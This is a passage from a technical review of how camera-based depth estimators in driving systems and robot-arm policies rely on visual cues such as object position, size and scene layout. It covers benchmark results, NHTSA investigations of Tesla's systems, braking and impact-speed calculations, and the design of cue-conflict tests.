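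The drift may also arise because the averages cover different objects at each camera height, since a raised camera sees over cars that would otherwise hide others. Giving the detector the true contact points from the simulator would show how much of the drift comes from each cause.

### What averaging gains

CHARM3R takes a simple average of the regressed and ground-based depth estimates inside the network. The drifts in the two estimates nearly cancel, so the average error stays below 0.1 m at both extreme heights. Strict accuracy rises from 7.23% to 27.33% with the raised camera and from 9.46% to 19.45% with the lowered one. Accuracy at the training height stays about the same.

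That is a clear improvement, but the detector still performs far worse than one trained at the new height. The ground-based estimate is also poor by itself, with a strict accuracy of only 26.61% at the training height. When the network learned how to weight the two estimates, accuracy with the raised camera was just 9.53%, and the average error was almost the same as with regressed depth alone. Nothing in training at one height favored the estimate that would help at another.

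A fixed average works here because the two errors happen to be similar in size and opposite in sign, but they may not cancel for another detector or camera. According to the paper, they don't fully cancel for distant objects. Beyond 30 m, strict accuracy was close to zero with or without the method, and a car on a fast road has to react to objects much farther away than that.

Training at several camera heights doesn't fully solve the problem either. A detector trained at both the car height and the lowest height did well at those two heights but failed at truck height.

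In the only test on real images, the researchers trained GUP Net on nuScenes and ran it on CODa, which a robot recorded on a Texas campus with its camera 0.75 m above the ground. Even with the looser 50% overlap, its accuracy for cars was 18.42% on nuScenes and 0.02% on CODa. CHARM3R raised the CODa figure to 0.30%, while a detector trained on CODa reached 28.56%. The lower camera can't explain so large a drop, since a similar change in the simulator left GUP Net with more than 40% by the same criterion. The two datasets also differ in their cameras and surroundings, which evidently matter more.

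### Small tilts and outdated calibration

A camera's pose can change even when it stays on the same vehicle, because potholes, braking and heavy loads tilt the car. In *Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2021) warped KITTI images to imitate random pitch and roll with a standard deviation of 1, evidently in degrees, and ran published detectors on them. The table gives accuracy for cars of moderate difficulty, with a required overlap of 50% in 3D.

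| Detector | 3D, original | 3D, tilted | 2D, original | 2D, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D-RPN | 50.5% | 31.1% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| SMOKE | 72.8% | 35.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| D4LCN | 45.6% | 29.2% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Kinematic3D | 39.5% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 55.1% |
| MonoEF | 72.8% | 70.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

SMOKE still detects almost every car in the tilted image, but its accuracy in locating them in 3D falls by half. Zhou and colleagues explain that such a detector treats the vertical shift as a change in distance.

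The MonoEF detector estimates the horizon and vanishing point from the image and corrects its internal features for the tilt. It lost only two percentage points of accuracy when the tilt was artificial. On real driving sequences, where the road tilts the camera, the same correction raised the accuracy of another detector, SMOKE, from 35.0% to 41.8%, or from 23.5% to 26.1% when training and testing used different sequences. The gain is smaller on real sequences than with artificial tilts, perhaps because real roads tilt the camera less or because the correction fits artificial tilts best. The labels for the real sequences came from a LiDAR detector and may contain errors.

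Lian and colleagues tested two detectors, M3D-RPN and CenterNet, on a wider set of changes. They rescaled images, cropped them, pasted in cars at consistent sizes and positions, and simulated a camera that had moved forwards or back. Accuracy for easy cars fell in every case, from 54.3% to between 25.6% and 40.2% for M3D-RPN and from 49.9% to between 23.3% and 38.8% for CenterNet. When the researchers supplied the correct values for everything except depth, the scores barely improved. When the detector had to predict only the object dimensions or only the image position, most scores were above 88%. The simulated camera movement relied on another network's depth estimates, so image defects may account for some of the accuracy lost in that test.

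Wrong calibration data can reduce performance in a similar way, even when the images are unchanged. In *MonoMIP*, Ulurak and Kıraç (2026) built a detector that uses the camera's known height to project image features onto four horizontal planes between the road and roof height. They then gave the detector a false camera height with the same images. A 10 cm error reduced strict accuracy on KITTI from 25.8% to 23.5% or 22.7%, depending on the error's direction, and a 20 cm error reduced it to 22.0% or 19.2%. Chance doesn't explain these losses, because ten training runs of the same detector differed by only about one point.

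A focal length wrong by 2.5% did more harm, lowering accuracy to about 15%. Two competing detectors had similar accuracy under the same error. The size formula accounts for much of this drop, because a 2.5% error shifts the estimated position of a car 30 m away by about 75 cm, which is nearly the largest shift allowed under the strict criterion. Ulurak and Kıraç did not test pitch or sloping roads.

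### From a distance error to an impact speed

Average precision doesn't indicate whether a car will stop in time. Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, can brake at 6 m/s², and starts braking half a second after the planner decides to brake. It covers 13.9 m in that half second and another 64.3 m while braking, for a total of 78.2 m. If the planner makes the decision 80 m from the vehicle, the car stops less than 2 m short of it.

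If the system overestimates distance by 25%, the obstacle is 64 m away when the estimate is 80 m. After the delay, 50.1 m remain. The equation v² = v₀² − 2as, with v₀ = 27.8 m/s, a = 6 m/s² and s = 50.1 m, gives an impact speed of 13 m/s, or 47 km/h.

| Distance overestimated by | True distance at the decision | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 m | Stops 1.8 m short |
| 5% | 76.2 m | 18 km/h |
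| 10% | 72.7 m | 29 km/h |
| 25% | 64.0 m | 47 km/h |
| 50% | 53.3 m | 62 km/h |

Small depth errors are dangerous because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A 5% error would hardly affect a benchmark score, and a 25% error is at the limit of what counts as correct under the δ1 metric.

A slightly misplaced horizon can cause an error of that size. With the camera from the earlier examples, the contact point of a vehicle at 64 m is less than 19 pixels below the horizon. If a system uses only the position formula and misplaces the horizon by under four pixels, or 0.3 degrees of pitch, it estimates the distance as 80 m instead of 64 m.

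A real car would keep updating its estimate and could brake harder once it detected the shortfall. Constant braking at 7.7 m/s² after the half-second delay would barely avoid the collision. That is possible on dry asphalt with good tyres, but probably not on a wet road. A wider margin also helps, but it causes more needless braking.

### Time to collision, video and extra cameras

Some warning systems use the time to collision instead of the distance. This time equals the distance divided by the speed at which the gap closes. In the example, the obstacle is 64 m away and the gap closes at 27.8 m/s, which leaves 2.3 seconds.

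A constant scale error doesn't change the estimated time to collision if the distance and closing speed come from the same depth estimates. If every distance is 25% too long, the obstacle seems to be 80 m away, but the gap also seems to shrink 25% faster, at 34.7 m/s, so the estimate is still 2.3 seconds. A camera can also measure this time without estimating depth, by dividing an object's apparent size by the rate at which it grows.

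This cancellation doesn't help with stopping distance, which depends on the car's real speed and tyre grip, not on the scale of the depth map. The error also returns if the software divides the camera's distance estimate by the speed from the wheel sensors, since 80 m at 27.8 m/s gives 2.9 seconds.

A depth error cancels out of the time to collision only if it multiplies every distance by the same constant factor. A misplaced horizon shifts 1/Z by a fixed amount, so the relative error in distance shrinks as the car approaches. If the error makes a distance 25% too long, the gap seems to close too fast, the time to collision is 20% too short, and the warning comes early. A camera tilt in the other direction makes distances too short and the warning late. A system that checks only distance or only time to collision can therefore miss an error that makes the other unsafe.

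Software can recover the scale from video. If the obstacle is stationary, its distance in metres is the time to collision multiplied by the car's own speed, here 2.3 s × 27.8 m/s = 64 m, whatever the object's size or the camera's height. The method works only while the car is moving, and it fails if the obstacle moves at an unknown speed. The obstacle's growth in the image is also hard to measure at long range. A car 1.5 m tall at 64 m is 17 pixels high and grows by about a quarter of a pixel per frame at 30 frames a second, so the software has to combine many frames.

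A second camera that sees the same object also determines the scale, but less precisely at long range. With KITTI's stereo pair, a car at 64 m shifts by 6.1 pixels between the two images, and a matching error of one pixel would change the estimate to 77 m or 55 m. Cameras farther apart measure distance more precisely, but many of the cameras on a car point in different directions and their views overlap little. None of these additional cues helps much when glare or fog affects every camera.

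### What official investigations have found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several failures of Tesla's camera-based systems. Its public documents describe in some detail what the cars did, but don't trace any of the failures to a depth cue.

The most serious case concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crash reports and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

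According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the software that detects impaired vision might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes there may be more cases, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

Reliance on a depth cue is only a possible explanation. Haze is a depth cue, so a network that relied on it might overestimate the distance to vehicles in fog. But the system estimates no distance for a vehicle it never detects, and the alleged defect is a failure to detect that the cameras are impaired.

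NHTSA (2026) opened the new analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to assess whether the system detects impaired vision and alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how far each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, when the Chinese car account 试驾备忘录 published an AI-generated article about it, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026).

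On 29 June 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 incidents but no crashes or injuries. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard and a steep fall in reports, to 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022.

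An underestimated distance, a false detection or a fault in the planning software would make a car brake for no visible reason. The published findings don't favour any one of these explanations over the others.

### Gates, trailers and other unusual obstacles

The clearest case involving unusual obstacles is the investigation of Actually Smart Summon, a feature that drives a Tesla slowly to its owner with no one at the wheel. Electrek reported that NHTSA counted 159 incidents, 97 of which involved crashes, and found no injuries. The agency closed the case in April 2026 without a recall, after Tesla had issued six software updates.

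Perception was probably part of the problem, since two of the updates changed it. According to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), the February 2025 update improved the cars' reaction to moving gates by using a network that works out which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The November 2025 update added object detections from a separate network.

An estimate based on the ground contact point would place the raised arm of a gate too far away, which fits these incidents. But a network might just as well have missed the thin bar, as MonoDepth missed objects without a shadow, so the depth explanation remains a guess. NHTSA added that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

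Occupancy networks have an advantage with unfamiliar obstacles. A 3D detector returns boxes only for the classes in its training labels, so it may return no box for a gate or a fallen mattress. An occupancy network marks space as free or occupied and doesn't need to classify the object there, although it still has to estimate the object's position from the image.

Detectors can perform poorly even on familiar classes of object if the objects are large. Kumar (2025), in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, links the poor detection of trailers, buses and trucks to fatal crashes. Other researchers had blamed a shortage of training examples or networks that take in too little of the image at once. Kumar found that detectors still did poorly on large objects in nearly balanced datasets, and argues that noise in the depth estimates disturbs training more when objects are large. The proposed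 remedy first marks the area that each object covers on a map seen from above, and it improved results for large objects in particular. The work studied research detectors, so it doesn't establish that the cars in those crashes failed for the same reason.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Waymo's driverless cars combine cameras with LiDAR and radar. The poor-visibility investigation has revived the argument over which approach is safer.

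According to 试驾备忘录, Elon Musk mainly argues that different sensors can contradict each other, and that the resulting confusion is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it on the grounds that it made the overall signal noisier. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla presented "direct photon counting", a way of using the camera's raw signal, as a solution to glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it.

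快科技 reports that Musk acknowledged in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. High-resolution radars are now common. The cost of LiDAR has also fallen, to around a thousand yuan according to 试驾备忘录, and most large Chinese carmakers use it as a backup for their cameras.

There is a strong case for adding LiDAR or radar to cameras, because both measure distance from the travel time of a signal and don't rely on visual depth cues. A new camera mount, a wrong focal length or a road painted on a wall doesn't affect their distance readings, as long as the sensors themselves are calibrated correctly. But dense fog scatters a LiDAR's laser beam, and older car radars have trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a sign.

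The contradictions Musk points to are a real engineering problem, but research on combining depth estimates suggests it can be solved. Bartolomei and colleagues trained their combined stereo method with one source or the other deliberately corrupted, and it stayed accurate even on their optical traps. The learned average in *CHARM3R* had no such training and ended up close to the estimate that failed at the new height. A carmaker that adds radar would have to train the software on cases where each sensor fails.

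Crash records can't settle the dispute yet, because nine crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how many miles FSD drove in fog, dust and low sun, or how often cars with radar crash in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode and for comparisons between versions of the system.

NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". 快科技 takes the document as a sign that Tesla may have known about the risk of removing radar. NHTSA more cautiously calls it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title alone proves little, since the document could concern a few situations or a radar that Tesla no longer considers adequate.

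A fairer comparison would use cars that carry a radar but drive by camera alone. Engineers could then count how often the radar detected a vehicle that the cameras missed, and how often it reported an obstacle on an empty road. Tesla may already have some such data from the cars it fitted with its own radar.

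## Grasping and visual shortcuts in robot manipulation

Unlike a car, which has to keep its distance from objects, a robot arm has to touch them. The arm works within about a metre of its target, and its fingers have to arrive within a centimetre or two of the right spot. It has no road plane to help it judge distance, because objects stand on shelves, in boxes and on top of one another. The camera sits either beside the table or on the robot's wrist, where its height and tilt change with every movement.

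For an object 60 cm away, a 10% scale error puts the depth estimate off by 6 cm. A gripper that opens 8 cm has only 1 cm to spare on each side of a cup 6 cm wide, so this error can bring a finger down on the cup. To stay within that 1 cm, the scale must be accurate to 1.7%. Any estimate between 48 and 75 cm counts as correct under the δ1 metric.

A wrist camera moves closer to the object as the robot reaches for it, so a 10% error in estimated distance shrinks to 1.5 cm when the object is 15 cm away. The robot can use these closer views to correct its path if it keeps re-estimating the distance, but not if it plans the whole grasp from the first image.

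Depth errors affect the arm either through a depth map passed to a grasp planner or through a learned policy that turns images directly into movement. With a learned policy, any reliance on a cue is hidden inside the network.

### Depth cameras on glass and steel

Grasp planners usually use a depth camera, which avoids most pictorial cues but has trouble with transparent and shiny objects. Reflections leave holes in the depth map, and when light passes through glass, the camera can record the distance to the table behind it. *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on TransCG, a dataset of transparent objects. The cameras returned no depth for 19% of the objects' pixels, and the remaining readings were wrong by 32 mm on average.

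*ClearDepth* (2024) describes how these errors make a grasp fail. The gripper may collide with glass that is missing from the depth map, or the planner may target noisy points where there is nothing to hold.

In depth completion, a network uses the colour image to fill holes and correct false readings in the depth image. In *ClearGrasp* (2019), an early example, a robot picked from piles of three to five transparent objects. Depth completion raised its success rate from 12% to 72% with parallel jaws and from 64% to 86% with a suction cup.

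Later trials showed similar gains. *HDCNet* (2025) tested nine transparent and reflective objects, with five attempts at each. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) used a robotic hand and a completion network called LingBot-Depth, trained on about 10 million images with missing depth.

| Trial | Camera's own depth | Completed depth |
|---|---|---|
| *HDCNet*, nine objects | 15.6% | 75.6% |
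| LingBot-Depth, steel cup | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| LingBot-Depth, transparent cup | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| LingBot-Depth, toy car | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| LingBot-Depth, transparent box | Ungraspable | 10 of 20 |

Twenty attempts per object are too few to establish a difference of four successes. Across the first three objects in the LingBot-Depth test, however, successes rose from 34 to 49 out of 60, which is unlikely to be chance. Grasps of the transparent box still failed half the time. In another trial, *TransGraspNet* (2026) picked up transparent laboratory ware in 48 of 50 attempts in simple scenes and 43 of 50 in hard ones. About one attempt in seven therefore failed in the hard scenes, which is a safety concern if the container holds a hazardous liquid such as acid.

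### Completion brings the picture cues back

A depth completion network has to rely on the color image where the depth camera fails. Fu and colleagues' network starts from a relative depth map that Depth Anything V2 predicts from that image. It combines this map with the camera's readings and an outline of the object, then tests candidate distances around its first estimate. Its final depth values can differ from the camera's readings.

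A colour image alone is not enough to estimate the depth of glass objects accurately. A version of *TransDiff* (2025) that received only the colour image had a relative error of 0.372 on the ClearGrasp dataset, or about 22 cm at a distance of 60 cm. The full method, which also used the depth camera, reduced this to 0.051, or 3 cm, probably because correct depth readings around the glass supply the scale.

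Completion networks are also sensitive to changes of dataset. Fu and colleagues tested their network and two others, all trained on TransCG, on four datasets not used in training. The table gives the mean error in millimetres.

| Test dataset | DFNet | ReMake | MIR-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCG (training source) | 12.6 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| TODD | 69.5 | 37.2 | 32.9 |
| HouseCat6D | 45.0 | 40.2 | 36.4 |
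| TRansPose | 116.5 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| ClearPose | 127.7 | 309.1 | 122.3 |

A depth error of 7 mm is small enough for many grasps, but an error of 33 mm or more is usually too large. BP-Net, a depth completion method for ordinary opaque scenes, scored 98% on δ1 on TransCG even though its mean error was 38 mm.

On a real arm, depth maps from the weaker methods led the planner to propose grasps in which the gripper would have hit the table. Fu and colleagues show better proposals with their own method but don't report how many grasps succeeded. They also acknowledge that a fully transparent object on a plain background may have almost no visible outline, so even a person couldn't determine its shape from one image.

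### What a successful policy may have learned

A learned policy usually trains by imitation, on recordings of a person or a planning program performing the task. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, which also take a written instruction. A policy can pass a test in several ways:

- It estimates where the object is, using depth cues such as size and position in the image.
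- It recognises the scene. The table's edge may reveal where the camera stands, or a particular view may have appeared with only one task.
- It repeats a memorised motion, which works as long as the object is where it was in training.

Moving the camera can disrupt all of these, so a drop in success afterwards doesn't prove that the policy misjudged depth.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, changing one condition at a time. The camera changes ranged from slight rotations to doubling the camera's distance. The table shows success rates for five of the policies.

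| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Object layout | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| Same, without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |

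The starting-pose column is the best evidence of memorised motion. Changing the arm's starting pose doesn't move the camera or the target, so most depth cues to the target are intact, but a motion copied from training now ends in the wrong place. The arm's unfamiliar appearance may explain part of the drop.

Fei and colleagues tested two kinds of layout change separately. For several policies, adding distracting objects had little effect on success, but moving the target reduced it sharply. They conclude that the policies had memorised positions. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the policies often still reached for the original one.

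*RageVLA* (2026) describes a more direct test of memorised motion. Its policy receives images and a list of detected objects with their positions. The researchers gave each object in the list another object's position and left the images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even in the original layouts, where a memorised motion should still have worked, so the policy does follow the list. But removing the list did not lower success in those layouts, so the policy must also have another way to do the task, which could still be memory.

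None of these experiments isolates a depth cue, but a test with a scaled replica could. If a mug 50 cm away were replaced with a copy 80% of its size, a policy that judged distance by familiar size would reach for a point 62.5 cm away, while a policy that repeated the same motion would still reach the right place.

### Newer policies and changes during the task

Average scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen, but camera changes remain a weakness. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) scored 87.8% overall, but 60.9% when the camera moved and 58.4% when the layout changed. The best competing policy reached about 76% under camera changes. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two percentage points under new lighting, backgrounds or image noise, but camera changes cut its success rate to 9.8%.

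These benchmarks change the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed it while the arm was approaching the object. It tested 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated trials. Both trials in a pair began with exactly the same movements, and then a single change was made in one of them. This separates the effect of the change from ordinary variation between runs.

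Every policy did worse, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target or its destination lowered scores by 21 to 52 points, and moving the camera or adding image noise lowered them by 13 to 50. Placing an obstacle in the arm's path lowered them by only 2 to 8 points, but the score measures whether the robot completed the task, so it is weak evidence of whether the arm hit the obstacle.

Delay could be part of the problem, because many policies plan several movements at once and finish them before processing a new image. Zhang and colleagues varied the time between images on 800 of the pairs, and the loss persisted at every setting. The policies may therefore also be failing to use the images they get.

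### When the camera view gives away the task

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced a scene-recognition shortcut on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, one showing the first task from camera A and the other showing the second task from camera B. When they asked for the second task from camera A, the robot often performed the first because it relied on the camera view and ignored the instruction.

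They trace such shortcuts to the way developers assemble large robot datasets, from many small collections that each have their own room, cameras and tasks. For two collections with no views or tasks in common, the link between view and task is

**normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4)**

The result is 1 if the view completely determines the task and 0 if the two are unrelated. C is the total variety of views and tasks within the two collections, measured in bits. With one view and one task in each collection, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common views and four tasks in each, C is 8 and the result falls to one third.

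More variety within each collection weakens the link by this measure, but the view still reveals which collection an image came from. Only overlap between the collections removes that clue. The trial on the real arm supports this:

| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task | Success with new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With synthetic images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |
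| With a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |

Adding camera views can make a policy less successful if each task has its own view. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of views from 2 to 10 this way, and one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

The background can also reveal where the camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, trained policies with many camera positions, either with the robot, table and floor fixed in place or with all of them shifted relative to one another. A standard policy did worse on all six simulated tasks in the shifted setup, apparently because it had used the table and floor to work out the camera's pose. This shortcut relies on recognizing the scene rather than on a cue to the object's distance, but the robot still misses the object when the shortcut fails.

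Their remedy is to give the policy the camera's pose directly, as six numbers per pixel that describe the line of sight through that pixel. In simulation, success rates rose for all three types of policy on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 34.8 percentage points, though many were still below 40%. Success rates also rose on three tasks with a real arm, where green cloth hid the background, but each setting had only 21 attempts.

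### Real tablecloths

New backgrounds and lighting often do little harm in simulation, but the results were worse in one test on real robots. *Mask World Model* (2026) trained policies on 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then changed the tablecloth, the lighting or the colour of the objects. The best policy succeeded in 27.5% of trials with a new tablecloth, 56.3% under new lighting and 42.5% with new object colours. Another policy succeeded in only 3.8% of trials with a new tablecloth.

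A tablecloth changes the surface pattern and the contrast at objects' outlines, but not the objects' size or position. Depth networks also depend on pattern and contrast, so the policies may have misjudged depth, or they may have failed to recognise the scene.

Such trials are slow. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that studies usually run fewer than 15 per task. The team ran 2,331 trials, varying object position, table height and camera view. Choosing each trial based on what earlier ones had left uncertain saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100.

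### More views and wrist cameras

Training on varied camera positions helps. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same program generated the training and test variations, so the gain may be smaller with a real camera mount. Success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so the retraining did much less to reduce reliance on memorised motion.

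Generating synthetic camera views costs less than filming from more positions. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), the success rate of a policy trained on only one view fell from about 65% to 7.5% when the camera moved at random. Adding synthetic views to the training data raised it to 40.5%.

Adding a wrist camera would be an even simpler remedy, but results from LIBERO-Plus may overstate its benefit because the benchmark moves only the camera beside the table. OpenVLA-OFT did far better under these camera changes with a wrist camera than without one. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials with the other camera's image blacked out. Because the wrist camera is not moved, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) calls its image an undisturbed shortcut and hides it in its experiments.

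*RoboLab* (2026) moved the external and wrist cameras in a detailed simulation. Policies tolerated changes to the external camera fairly well but often needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual pose. A wrist camera therefore helps when the external camera is knocked, but it is also vulnerable, because the wrist is the part of the robot most likely to bump into things. After a collision or gripper change, an engineer should check the wrist camera's mount before running the policy again.

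### Adding a depth camera to a policy

Measured depth ought to reduce a policy's dependence on picture cues. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* by measuring the faults of a real wrist-mounted depth camera and reproducing them in simulation. At the simulated working distance, the camera's noise was only 0.19 mm, but 16% of its pixels had no reading.

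The policies received the colour images, the depth map and a mask marking the pixels with valid depth. The table shows the change in success rate on a cube-picking task, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of policy without depth. Each column covers a different image encoder, and each figure is the average of eight training runs.

| Depth supplied | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
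| Complete, with the camera's noise | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 |
| Complete, with 20 times the noise | +11.0 | +7.3 | +5.6 |
| With the camera's noise and holes | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Holes filled and marked as valid | +7.1 | +7.4 | +10.6 |
| Complete in training, holes in use | −4.1 | −14.2 | −27.1 |

Holes in the depth maps remove the benefit of depth, while noise has little effect. To find out why, Rasool and colleagues gave the trained policies depth maps from a different scene. Policies trained on complete depth lost 8 to 33 points, so they had been using depth. Those trained on depth with holes lost at most 2.4 points, so they had learned to ignore it and rely on the colour images. An engineer could add a depth camera that works perfectly and still have a policy that depends on cues in the colour images.

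The last row of the table is the most worrying for safety. A policy trained on clean simulated depth can do much worse with a real camera than one trained without depth.

Filling each hole from the nearest valid pixel and marking it as valid restored most of the benefit. However, the simulated holes were random squares, whereas real ones cluster on glass and shiny metal. The valid reading nearest to a hole on a drinking glass may come from the table behind it, and the policy would then receive a false distance marked as valid. The study covers two simulated cube tasks. On the stacking task, about half of the benefit also appeared when the depth input was constant, so the extra network layers must have contributed.

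Another option is to convert depth into a point cloud, a set of points in the robot's own coordinates. Jiang and colleagues note that such representations naturally handle changes in camera position. Point clouds still require correct calibration, and any holes in the depth map carry over to them.

### Force, dropped loads and people nearby

If a robot overestimates a distance, its arm pushes too far. Many arms behave like a spring around their target position. If the spring's stiffness is 2,000 N/m and the target lies 6 cm inside the table, the arm presses down with 120 N, about the weight of 12 kg. Fingers caught underneath would take that force. If the robot underestimates the distance, its gripper closes too early and may hold only the rim, so the object slips out as the arm lifts it. Force limits and contact sensors reduce the harm in both cases, and they don't depend on visual cues.

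To protect people who walk up to it, a robot needs a sensor that detects them in time. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that robot safety standards assume. The robot needs 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop. In that half second the person covers 80 cm and the arm 30 cm, so the robot must start responding when they are 1.1 m apart. If it overestimates the distance by 25%, it starts responding when they are only 88 cm apart, and the arm is still moving at about 0.3 m/s when they meet.

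The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, sets a reliability requirement for protective functions instead of naming one permitted sensor. The 2011 edition, replaced in 2025, required by default that no single fault disable the function and that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours. Separate IEC specifications for camera-based protective devices cover stereo matching and comparison with a reference pattern, but a network that infers distance from a single image uses neither technique.

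A learned depth network would have difficulty meeting such a requirement, although the requirement doesn't explicitly ban one. Duplicating a part protects against a broken wire, but two copies of the same network will both fail to detect the same person in dark clothing. None of the manipulation studies above tests depth estimation as a protective function, and a success rate of 90% or even 99% is far below the reliability required. Learned depth can still make a robot slow down earlier than its protective sensor requires, as long as it can never cancel or delay a stop.

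## Tests that reveal cue reliance before deployment

An object's size and position in an ordinary road photo imply the same distance, so a network's error on held-out images can't show which cue it uses. Adding more images from the same camera on similar roads doesn't help. Liu and colleagues note that models with the best accuracy on one dataset often learned its biases, such as its limited depth range or field of view.

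An average also hides how often a model fails badly, as the failure rates measured by Jiang and colleagues showed.

### Designing a cue-conflict test

A useful test starts with a list of the cues a network could use, the assumption behind each, and a realistic change that violates that assumption.

| Cue | Assumption | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | Flat ground, known camera height and tilt | A new mount, hard braking, a raised barrier |
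| Apparent size | Known object size and focal length | A scaled replica, a new lens |
| Dark lower edge | Objects have dark tyres or cast shadows | A pale box flush with the floor, headlights |
| Familiar surroundings | The same room or streets as in training | A new tablecloth, a mural that fills the view |

The tester then changes one cue and holds the others fixed. For position and size, this takes four versions of each picture: one where both cues imply 20 m, one where both imply 40 m, and two where one cue implies 20 m and the other 40 m. The consistent versions need as much care as the conflicting ones. When Lian and colleagues pasted cars at consistent sizes and positions, their program sampled a new distance, calculated the car's position and size from it, and chose another scene if the two formulas disagreed. Without that check, a road at a slightly different height would create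 an accidental conflict.

Consistent pasting lowered the detectors' accuracy even though both cues were intact. A tester who compared conflicting pictures with untouched photos would therefore attribute the loss caused by editing to the cue. The consistent paste is a better baseline, and pasting an object back into its original place shows how much the cut edges affect accuracy. For the zoom test, Noor and Arifin's blurred but unzoomed photos served the same purpose.

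Tests that remove an input also need a control. Rasool and colleagues measured how much a robot policy relied on its depth camera by setting every pixel in the depth map to the frame's median depth. A policy might fail on such a map only because it had never received one, so they also ran the test with depth from another scene, which looks normal but is wrong. They kept both measures separate from the benefit of adding depth, because only a comparison within a single trained policy shows what that policy relies on.

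If the test asks which of two objects is nearer, the tester should choose scenes in which each shortcut, such as picking the lower object, gives the right answer half the time, as Dan did in *CueClash*. Otherwise, a model could score well on indoor photos, where the lower object is usually nearer, without estimating depth. The scenes where a shortcut fails should also match, in distance and occlusion, the scenes where it works, or a model may do worse on them only because they are harder.

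The report should give the result for each group of scenes, including the worst, and the share of trials in which the error exceeds what the robot can tolerate. In the grasping example, that limit was 1.7% of the distance. The team should run new trials on the worst group to check whether the weakness is real, because chance alone produces some bad results. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time everywhere and a team tests it on 20 groups of 15 trials. The chance that at least one group will have four or more failures, a rate of 27% or higher, is about two in three.

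### Measuring how much weight a cue has

The result of a conflict test can be expressed as a cue weight. Let Zₚ be the distance that position implies, Zₛ the distance that size implies and Ẑ the model's estimate. A program fits

**log Ẑ = c + wₚ log Zₚ + wₛ log Zₛ**

to many pictures. Logarithms suit the problem because both distance formulas are products and quotients, so the errors are naturally ratios.

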